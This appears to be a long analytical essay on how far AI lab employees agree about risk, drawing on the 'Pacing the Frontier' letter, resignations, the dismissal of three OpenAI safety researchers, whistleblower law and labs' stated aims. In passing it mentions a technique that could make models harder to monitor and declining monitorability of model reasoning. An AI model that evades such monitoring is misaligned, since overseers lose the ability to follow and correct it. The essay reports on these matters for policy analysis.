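Employees who don't sign a letter don't necessarily disagree with it, although some surely do. Lab employees sign in much greater numbers in some circumstances. In November 2023, about 90% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter calling for Sam Altman's return as chief executive, but their own company was in crisis and colleagues all around them were signing.

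### One request, many reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for agreement on a particular step among people who disagree on the reasons for it. Two judges can agree that a newspaper should win its case even if one cares about the individual's right to speak and the other about the public's need for information. They don't have to settle which reason is right first, and they might never settle it.

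*Pacing the Frontier* is a good example because many signatories explained their views. By the end of launch day, 70 of them had left public comments on the site, all in a personal capacity. Here are some of their reasons and reservations, from akrolsmir's copy.

| Signatory | Reason or reservation |
|---|---|
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | The world may soon want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban |
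| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | AI isn't yet advancing dangerously fast, but it might |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, so any attempt should be planned in advance |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The US should keep its lead, and any slowdown must bind its competitors |
| Michael Thiessen, Google | China has shown an interest in working together on safety |
| Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | Many plans for a pause would leave AI in a few hands, and better ones take time to design |
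| Francesca Surraco, Anthropic | Governments should regulate AI now, to protect jobs, democracy and the environment as well as safety |
| Joseph Krisciunas, OpenAI | Governments need to understand AI, but we should be wary of how they use it |

Some of these people disagree about facts. Carroll and Hadfield differ on how close the danger is, and Thiessen sounds more hopeful about China than Moore does. Others disagree about policy. Surraco wants binding rules immediately, whereas Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped any new powers would not be "expansive or excessive".

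Some signers also appear to have different values. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Vie McCoy of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, signed too, but promised followers who want faster progress that she would fight any permanent pause and was on the side of "eliminating death and disease". Someone who sees AI as a cure for death has a lot to lose from slowing down. The two would probably disagree about how long a pause should last.

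They could still both sign because the statement only asks for preparation. A person who cares only about the costs and benefits should support preparing if:

Probability that pacing will be needed × benefit of having the tools ready > cost of developing them

If the tools would be worth 50 times their cost when needed, anyone who thinks the chance of needing them is above 2% should sign. One signatory might put that chance at 5% and another at 90%, and their signatures wouldn't show the difference.

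Agreement of this kind is sturdier than the "spurious unanimity" Mongin described, because it need not rest on contradictory beliefs. Hadfield and Carroll could both be right to want the tools, whatever happens next. For some other pairs, whether both could be right depends on the design, because a system that protected America's lead enough to satisfy Moore might concentrate power in the way Drago fears.

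The agreement covers only the preparation. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" and wrote that building the capacity for it is different from deciding whether to use it. She wanted rigorous evidence and broad international consensus before anyone used it. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. If governments built the tools tomorrow, these two signatories might well disagree about whether to use them.

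The 70 signatories who commented are only 6% of the total and aren't a random sample, so the others may have more ordinary views. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that for many people the motive was probably "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

### Did vague wording hide the disagreement?

Nate Soares of MIRI, a very pessimistic AI safety organisation, criticised the statement clause by clause for understating the danger. thezvi reproduces much of his criticism. Soares objected to the opening claim that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". In his view, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement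 that better commutes were not guaranteed. He was harsher about the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought implied that AI was a good thing needing only a little extra care.

He also thought the public would take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, while many signatories would mean machines that replace humanity. He wanted them to write that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He called the statement progress and appreciated how clearly it raised the possibility of automated AI research, but he thought it fell far short of real candour.

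Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He also found the opening too weak and preferred Soares's version of the sentence about stopping. But he thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures, and that the letter was already as explicit as it could be without losing people. He thought its ambiguity about risks was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign even if they were unsure whether the time to act had come or didn't share a particular view of the danger.

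Events in 2023 support his guess about wording. Altman did not sign the Future of Life Institute's pause letter that March, complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) noted that the 22-word statement had little room for more nuance but dropped the pause. Several other leading figures also signed the second text but not the first, accepting more alarming language once it came without a request to stop work.

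Mowshowitz's defence makes the statement more useful politically but weaker as evidence. He called the number of signatures strong evidence that support for avoiding human extinction was greater than people had thought. But if the organisers chose words that people could accept without endorsing any particular view of the risks, the number can't show how many signatories share his view. It does show that over a thousand lab employees think uncontrolled acceleration is a real enough possibility to prepare for, which is more than many outsiders believed.

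Soares's complaint about the word "pace" is a separate issue, because the signatories may disagree about the request itself. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the word means controlling when developers in a particular country, or worldwide, build AI above a certain level of capability. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), it means running research below full speed, for example by capping the computing power that labs use for it.

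A lab that researched at full speed but postponed training any model above the agreed level would be pacing by Lifland and colleagues' definition but not by Parrack's. Grace Atwood of Anthropic, who signed, offered a third definition, in which slowing down means moving more research and development into safety rather than doing less of it. Lauren Deason of Meta supported international cooperation to define the term and wrote that "much more clarity will be needed".

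### Three earlier letters

Employees and leaders of AI companies had signed several well-known letters before this one. The letters differ in how much the signers asked for and whom they asked.

| Letter | Request | Who signed | What signing cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Lab leaders, academics and other public figures | Almost nothing | Governments took up the subject, and labs kept building |
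| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Possible damage to careers | California protected some AI whistleblowers in a 2025 law |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Refuse to let the military use models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight | Hundreds of staff of Google and OpenAI | Publicly opposing a deal their employers might want | OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within days |
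| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Help develop tools for slowing AI | Over 1,300 lab employees | Little at OpenAI and Anthropic, more at Meta | Lab leaders backed pacing in September, but the White House resisted |

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, all signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Their signatures are good evidence that leaders of rival labs were willing to publicly call extinction a serious risk, which was much less common at the time. But calling the reduction of that risk a "global priority" did not commit signatories to giving anything up. They could keep training larger models without contradicting the statement, and the labs did so.

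The Right to Warn letter had far fewer signatories, who were taking a bigger risk. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent staff from criticising them over safety, and to create an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

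The letter's thirteen signatures can show that some insiders felt strongly enough to take a risk, and that current OpenAI staff considered it unwise to be named, but they are too few to show what most lab employees thought. Three of the seven people named on the letter, Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, appear again on the 2026 list. By then Saunders and Ziegler were at Anthropic, which supported what they were signing.

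We Will Not Be Divided, an open letter by staff at Google and OpenAI, asked the two companies' leaders to stand by the same two limits on military use of AI models that Anthropic had refused to drop. The Pentagon was negotiating with Anthropic's rivals at the time. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon respected both limits, but critics doubted this.

This letter is the clearest evidence of the four that staff at rival companies share a value, because its signatories asked their employers to refuse two named uses of AI even if that meant losing a customer. It also fits the strong opposition to autonomous weapons that Zhang and colleagues found among AI researchers in 2019. The signatories were still a small minority of Google's workforce, though, and asking an employer to give up a contract is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

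By contrast, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked somebody else to act. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected: "It is their company. They could just stop." That objection has some force against Amodei, who runs a company, but very little against an engineer at Google, who can't make Google stop. It also doesn't address the signatories' argument that a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, partly accepted the objection and urged labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

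### Letters can change what people are willing to say

Schulman said he also signed to establish "common knowledge". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The Center for AI Safety had the same aim in 2023. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the US and the labs could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

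An open letter can increase visible agreement without changing anyone's mind, which makes letters harder to use as a measure of agreement. Once staff could see that more than a thousand people in the industry shared a worry, those who had kept quiet about it had less reason to stay silent.

The July statement made "pacing" a respectable word for company staff to use, and it may have done the same for their chief executives. On 12 September 2026, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Amodei published an essay arguing that labs must pace the frontier. Within nine hours, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, all supported him, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Berkowitz also points to public anger and the threat of legislation before the midterm elections, and no one knows how much the July statement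 contributed.

Amodei and Altman went further than the July signatories in one respect. Both promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported, and neither made this depend on a new law. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing voluntarily as well. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies being regulated.

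The US government, which the staff had asked for help, was less receptive. Later that month President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the Trump administration as lonely in insisting that AI development accelerate without government ground rules.

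## What do resignations and dismissals reveal about disagreement?

Resigning is better evidence of sincerity than signing an open letter, which takes a minute. Someone who resigns can lose their salary, their shares and most of their influence over what the company does next.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation have two main options, to leave (exit) or to stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and readier to complain first. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even after lorries began to compete with them, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. Similarly, if the staff who care most about safety are the first to leave an AI lab, managers may hear fewer complaints afterwards.

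A public resignation over safety shows that at least one insider disagreed strongly enough to give up a job, but it is very weak evidence of how many colleagues agree. Suppose ten people at a company of 5,000 publicly resign over safety in one year. If one in ten people who share their view resigns this way, only 2% of the staff share it, but if one in 200 does, 40% share it.

People who resign over "safety" may also mean different things by it. In February 2026 a researcher left OpenAI because she feared its plans for adverts in ChatGPT could lead to manipulating users, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", which Gizmodo found too vague to explain much. We can't tell from either resignation how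 the person's view of extinction risk compared with their colleagues' views.

### Five days without Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist who sat on the board, was central to the decision. Altman returned five days later, and most of the board left.

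The board said little at the time about what Altman had done. An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance", and Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, denied that a specific disagreement over safety was the cause. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, gave a fuller account in May 2024. She alleged that he had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by him. By then, a law firm had investigated and concluded that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal".

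Toner's main complaint was that the board couldn't trust what Altman told it. That matters for safety because a board can't supervise precautions it has false information about. But Altman and the board could have had this conflict even if they had agreed on how much risk to accept.

Three days after the removal, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned. The letter eventually had 745 signatures from about 770 employees, or 97%. People have explained this near-unanimity in several ways:

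- **Loyalty.** Many staff admired Altman or wanted to stay with their colleagues. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jakub Pachocki, then its director of research, had both resigned in his support on the first day.
- **Shared mission.** Someone who believed that OpenAI was the best hope of developing AI well might have thought the board was about to destroy it.
- **Money.** The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a sale of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk.
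- **Fear.** Toner later said that many employees expected retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

All four motives would lead an employee to sign, and most people probably had more than one. Comparing how often staff with few shares and staff with many signed might normally help separate the motives, but because 97% signed, there is almost no difference between groups to explain.

Sutskever's signature shows that signing the letter revealed little about the signer's views. He had helped to remove Altman, but then publicly apologised for his part and joined the demand for the board, including himself, to resign. He might have signed to save the company without changing his mind about Altman's honesty.

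The threat also required less sacrifice from the staff than an ordinary resignation. Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to start a new AI team, so the staff had somewhere to go together, and the threat worked before they had to carry it out. In Hirschman's terms, they were using the possibility of exit to strengthen their voice.

The letter also did not show that OpenAI's staff agreed about safety. Altman had written to them in 2019 about the company's rival "tribes". Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that nearly half of the staff focused on the long-term risks of AI had left over the several months to August 2024, though he could not speak for everyone's reasons.

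Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever until both left and the company disbanded it. Leike explained his resignation by saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He went to Anthropic, as did OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and Sutskever, also a co-founder, started his own AI company. All three still wanted to work at a company building advanced AI, so their departures are better evidence of disagreement with OpenAI than of opposition to building advanced AI.

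### The price of criticising OpenAI

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which "vest", or become the employee's own, after a set time. Staff leaving OpenAI used to risk losing even vested shares if they wouldn't sign an exit agreement promising never to criticise the company. OpenAI has since dropped these agreements.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing about $2 million in shares, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative puts at 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's exit agreements became public that May. Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision that let the company cancel former employees' shares, but some people did not believe him. OpenAI let Kokotajlo keep his shares, and he later helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter.

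He therefore lost much less than he expected. His refusal is just as strong as evidence of his priorities, because at the time he had good reason to think he would lose the money.

The agreements also make OpenAI's earlier departures hard to interpret. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, they bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Because the agreements greatly restricted what former employees could say, people would have kept quiet whether they left happy or horrified, so the small number of public complaints before May 2024 is very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

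### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly," in a post that soon had more than 115 million views.

He thought the two companies were failing in different ways. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

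If that is right, the two workforces have different beliefs about the danger, but their employers are doing much the same thing. But this is one man's impression, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. A higher share of Anthropic's staff signed the July statement on pacing, which fits what he said but could have other causes.

Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". His testimony implies that labs' leaders are more worried than they appear, but outsiders can't check it unless those people come forward.

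Two of his colleagues did so within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how to oversee AI, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. He said they kept building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers only had methods to "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour.

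The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. They are also more informative in one respect, because Hubinger and Marks still worked there and were speaking partly about their own jobs, while anyone could dismiss Coxon as an unhappy former employee.

Coxon's behaviour does not fit well with the suspicion among critics, noted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that lab staff exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful and to attract regulation that favours big companies. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too. It is also hard to see why an employee trying to please investors would announce,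 shortly before a planned stock market listing, that the company had no plan for its biggest problem.

Hubinger's and Marks's use of "we" and "AI developers" calls for more caution, because Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate and neither published a survey of colleagues. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If true, this would matter a great deal because senior people make the decisions, but he may mostly know senior people who work on safety.

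### Similar fears, different decisions

Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone within about a decade, but Coxon left the industry and Hubinger kept his job. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* attributes the difference to how they judged the argument that stopping would only hand the lead to someone less worried. Coxon did not think this was a good enough reason to carry on, and Hubinger apparently did.

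Their jobs may explain some of the difference. Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's is meant to make them safer. Someone who thought AI was advancing too fast could, without contradiction, want pretraining researchers to leave and alignment researchers to stay. Hubinger and Coxon could therefore have the same values and the same beliefs about the risk, and both be making the right choice.

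Anthropic could presumably hire someone else to do Coxon's work, so his absence alone would barely slow the company. His public warning may have had a larger effect. The speaker of New York City's council asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Hubinger also attracted attention with his reply, without having to resign.

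They may also judge the company differently. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. Someone who found those fears reasonable would have a stronger case for staying.

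At least one of Coxon's objections doesn't depend on a forecast. He thinks private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop this kind of AI. A person could accept that Anthropic was the most careful lab and still think it had no right to make that decision for everyone else. Carlsmith considered a similar question, whether it was permissible to work at Anthropic, and made the opposite choice.

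Money could have influenced people's choices too. An employee who stays keeps earning shares, and Anthropic was reportedly hoping to go public at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Three public posts are not enough to tell how much each consideration mattered. But estimates of the risk alone clearly do not determine whether someone stays or leaves, and people who stay at a lab may be just as frightened as those who leave.

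### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Resignations at least come with the employee's own explanation. After a dismissal, the employer has an explanation too, and outsiders may be unable to check either one.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, for which Korbak was the technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI said in its first statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

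A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied wrongdoing and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. They also gave brief explanations on social media, which Forlini (2026) collected in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, according to the researcher | The researcher's defence |
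|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, orally, that it was how he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation |
| Wang | OpenAI told her it was her access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
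| Balesni | He believes it was for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term corporate interests | He removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and senior people knew about his work with other companies |

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not specify the violations.

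According to reports later that month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' phones and found they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It also noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, so the company may have had other reasons to worry about security.

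The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages don't prove or disprove this, because a leaker would want to use them but so would many people who care about privacy, and neither side can show what was in the deleted messages.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to tell them by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Citing The New York Times, they also said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that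 the models could ship on time.

OpenAI and the researchers could both be partly right. A company can have a real rule, catch people breaking it, and enforce it more strictly because it finds those people inconvenient. To tell whether this happened, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI treated staff who broke the same rule but had never raised safety concerns.

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also dismissed a safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". These cases may look like a pattern only because dismissals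 of safety staff make the news more often than other dismissals.

It is also unclear how much the three researchers and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about AI itself. One of the researchers' main concerns was "monitorability", or how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They agreed with Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, that monitorability was fragile and getting worse, and their letter quotes him approvingly.

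They wanted outside safety groups to have close contact with OpenAI's researchers, and feared that the company would use their dismissal to restrict that contact. But they didn't oppose all secrecy. When The Information published an article in September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make AI harder to monitor, some people suspected they were the source. They denied it and said the leak had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. Both sides therefore saw some need for confidentiality, and disagreed largely about which outsiders to trust and who should decide.

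### What later surveys will miss

Resignations and dismissals change who is left to answer a survey. In a hypothetical safety team of 40, 20 people think the company is reckless. Over a year, 12 of these critics and four other members leave. Eight critics remain in a team of 24, so their share has fallen from 50% to 33% without anyone changing their mind. If half of the remaining critics hide their view out of fear, a survey will find only 17%, which the company could present as an improvement in morale.

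Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect, but it would be surprising if there were none. Wang expected the remaining staff to conclude, "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

Outside researchers may also find interviews harder to arrange. Even if they promise not to name a participant, they can't stop an employer from looking at the participant's phone. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team had also built a version of ChatGPT that could compare leaked news stories with internal messages and documents to find out which employees had access to the information. Field and colleagues interviewed company researchers before these reports came out. The same people might be less frank today, or might not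 agree to talk.

A survey could partly correct for this by including people who left in the previous two or three years and reporting their answers separately. Unhappy people are more likely to leave, so the answers would still be a biased sample of views at the company, but comparing them with those of current staff would show whether people at the company had come to agree more or whether its critics had left.

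### How well can staff speak up safely?

Staff would have less need to choose between silence and resignation if they trusted their company's channels for raising concerns. In mid-2025, *Call on AI companies* found that only one of six leading AI companies, OpenAI, had published its whistleblowing policy, and it had done so after the outcry over its exit agreements. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected using them to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

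Publishing a policy doesn't prove that it works. The campaign behind the post also wanted companies to publish how many reports they received, how each was resolved, and how many people complained of retaliation. These figures would be useful evidence about disagreement because they would include some of the people who object but stay. However, a very low number of reports could mean either that staff are content or that they are afraid to report.

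American whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. For example, an employee who reports that their company has broken its own safety framework may have no protection unless the company has made an enforceable promise.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first US state law to protect AI whistleblowers, according to AIWI. It protects employees who report catastrophic danger even if no other law has been broken, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would require companies to set up internal reporting channels, according to the campaign's organisers.

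Neither law would necessarily have protected Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Both mainly protect people who report a danger to the authorities or to someone responsible inside the company. They are much less help to a researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator and whose employer later decides that the conversation went too far.

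## Do rival companies want the same things, and can they cooperate?

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published accounts of what they are building and why. All five companies expect enormous benefits from AI and accept that it could be very dangerous. They differ more in whom they fear and in why they think they should be among those building it.

The table summarises their positions. The main sources for the last three companies are Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, and xAI's 2025 risk framework together with Elon Musk's public remarks.

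| Company | What it wants AI for | Dangers it stresses | Why it builds AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping everyone pursue their own goals | Power in a few hands, loss of human control, pathogens, cyberattacks | AI will greatly improve life, and stopping it would be hard and risky |
| Anthropic | Decades of medical and scientific progress in a few years | Authoritarian states with the best AI, misuse, misaligned models | Powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should be at the frontier |
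| Google DeepMind | Scientific discovery, including cures for diseases | Misuse and misaligned models | Responsible developers and democracies should lead |
| Meta | A "personal superintelligence" for everyone | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, centrally controlled AI | Otherwise a few organisations will direct superintelligence |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | Malicious use, loss of control, AI trained to be untruthful | Its rivals can't be trusted to build truthful AI |

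### Whom each company fears

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes in *Our principles* that he would rather see power spread among people than have a "small handful of companies" control superintelligence, so he wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible. Zuckerberg similarly says that other developers want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on handouts, whereas Meta would give each person an AI that serves their own aims.

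Dario Amodei of Anthropic also fears concentrated power, but he worries more about governments. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he described two "nightmare scenarios" for national security. His primary concern was that authoritarian states would build better AI than the US has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. Cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious alignment problems came second. So the head of the lab best known for worrying about rogue AI also has a strong reason to want America to stay ahead. He was ranking only threats to national security, though, so this doesn't show that he considers a Chinese lead worse than human extinction.

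Companies rarely publish how they would trade one goal against another. Altman came close when he wrote that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning that people would get less freedom to use AI so that society could cope with it better. He didn't say how much less freedom or what would trigger the change. He promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty, but also called OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "a misplaced worry". These statements don't show how much evidence of danger would persuade him to hold a model back now.

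### Why build something dangerous?

Anthropic began with a disagreement inside OpenAI. Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Singju Post (2025). He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. Like OpenAI, they expected larger models to keep getting more capable. But Amodei has said he wasn't convinced OpenAI was serious about handling the consequences, and that starting a new company is more productive than arguing with someone else's vision for their company.

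Anthropic calls its decision to build AI a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. One reason is that researchers need very capable models to study the problems such models cause. The Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on "access to frontier technology", so a shortage of computing power or a botched training run would also set back that work. Anthropic also hopes that a careful, successful company can influence the law and push competitors to copy its precautions.

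The bet succeeds only if these benefits outweigh the harm from speeding up the race and AI would be built anyway. The second condition is less certain than it was. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, as Axios reported. No such agreement exists yet, but if the leading developers could agree to stop and check that the others had stopped, "someone else will build it" would no longer be a good reason to continue.

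OpenAI gives similar reasons. In its 2018 charter, which it still describes as guiding its work, OpenAI says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. In a 2023 post on governing superintelligence, it added that it expected AI to lead to a much better world, and that trying to stop its creation would be risky and difficult. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it on problems like cancer.

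Many of these companies were founded out of distrust of an earlier one. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would control AI. Amodei left OpenAI because he doubted its leaders, and co-founded Anthropic. Musk came to distrust both OpenAI and Google, and started xAI in 2023. Each founder may have been right about the company he distrusted, but the result was four competing labs instead of one. At most one can be the most careful, and founders are poor judges of whether their own lab is.

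The charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noted that Altman's 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside. Even in 2018, the promise left OpenAI to decide for itself whether a rival shared its values.

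### What Chinese developers have promised

The leading Chinese developers have equally ambitious goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence that could improve itself.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on the risks of advanced AI. American and European labs had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul that May, and the Beijing company Zhipu AI signed those too. The Seoul signatories also agreed to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't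 keep its risk below that level. The Chinese commitments were less specific about when a company should stop developing or releasing a model.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged the main objection to releasing model weights, which is that further training by users could undermine the model's safety protections. DeepSeek released the weights anyway, so it seems to agree with Western critics of open models on many of the facts but to value openness more, or to think R1 wasn't capable enough for the danger to matter. At a conference that November, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli said he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because it could take most people's jobs within 20 years.

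Amodei would not find these commitments very reassuring, even if the companies kept all of them. He worries most about what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI, and thorough testing would only make a model more useful to that government. He is more hopeful about the danger of biological weapons, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation there because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

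### The Pentagon and its suppliers

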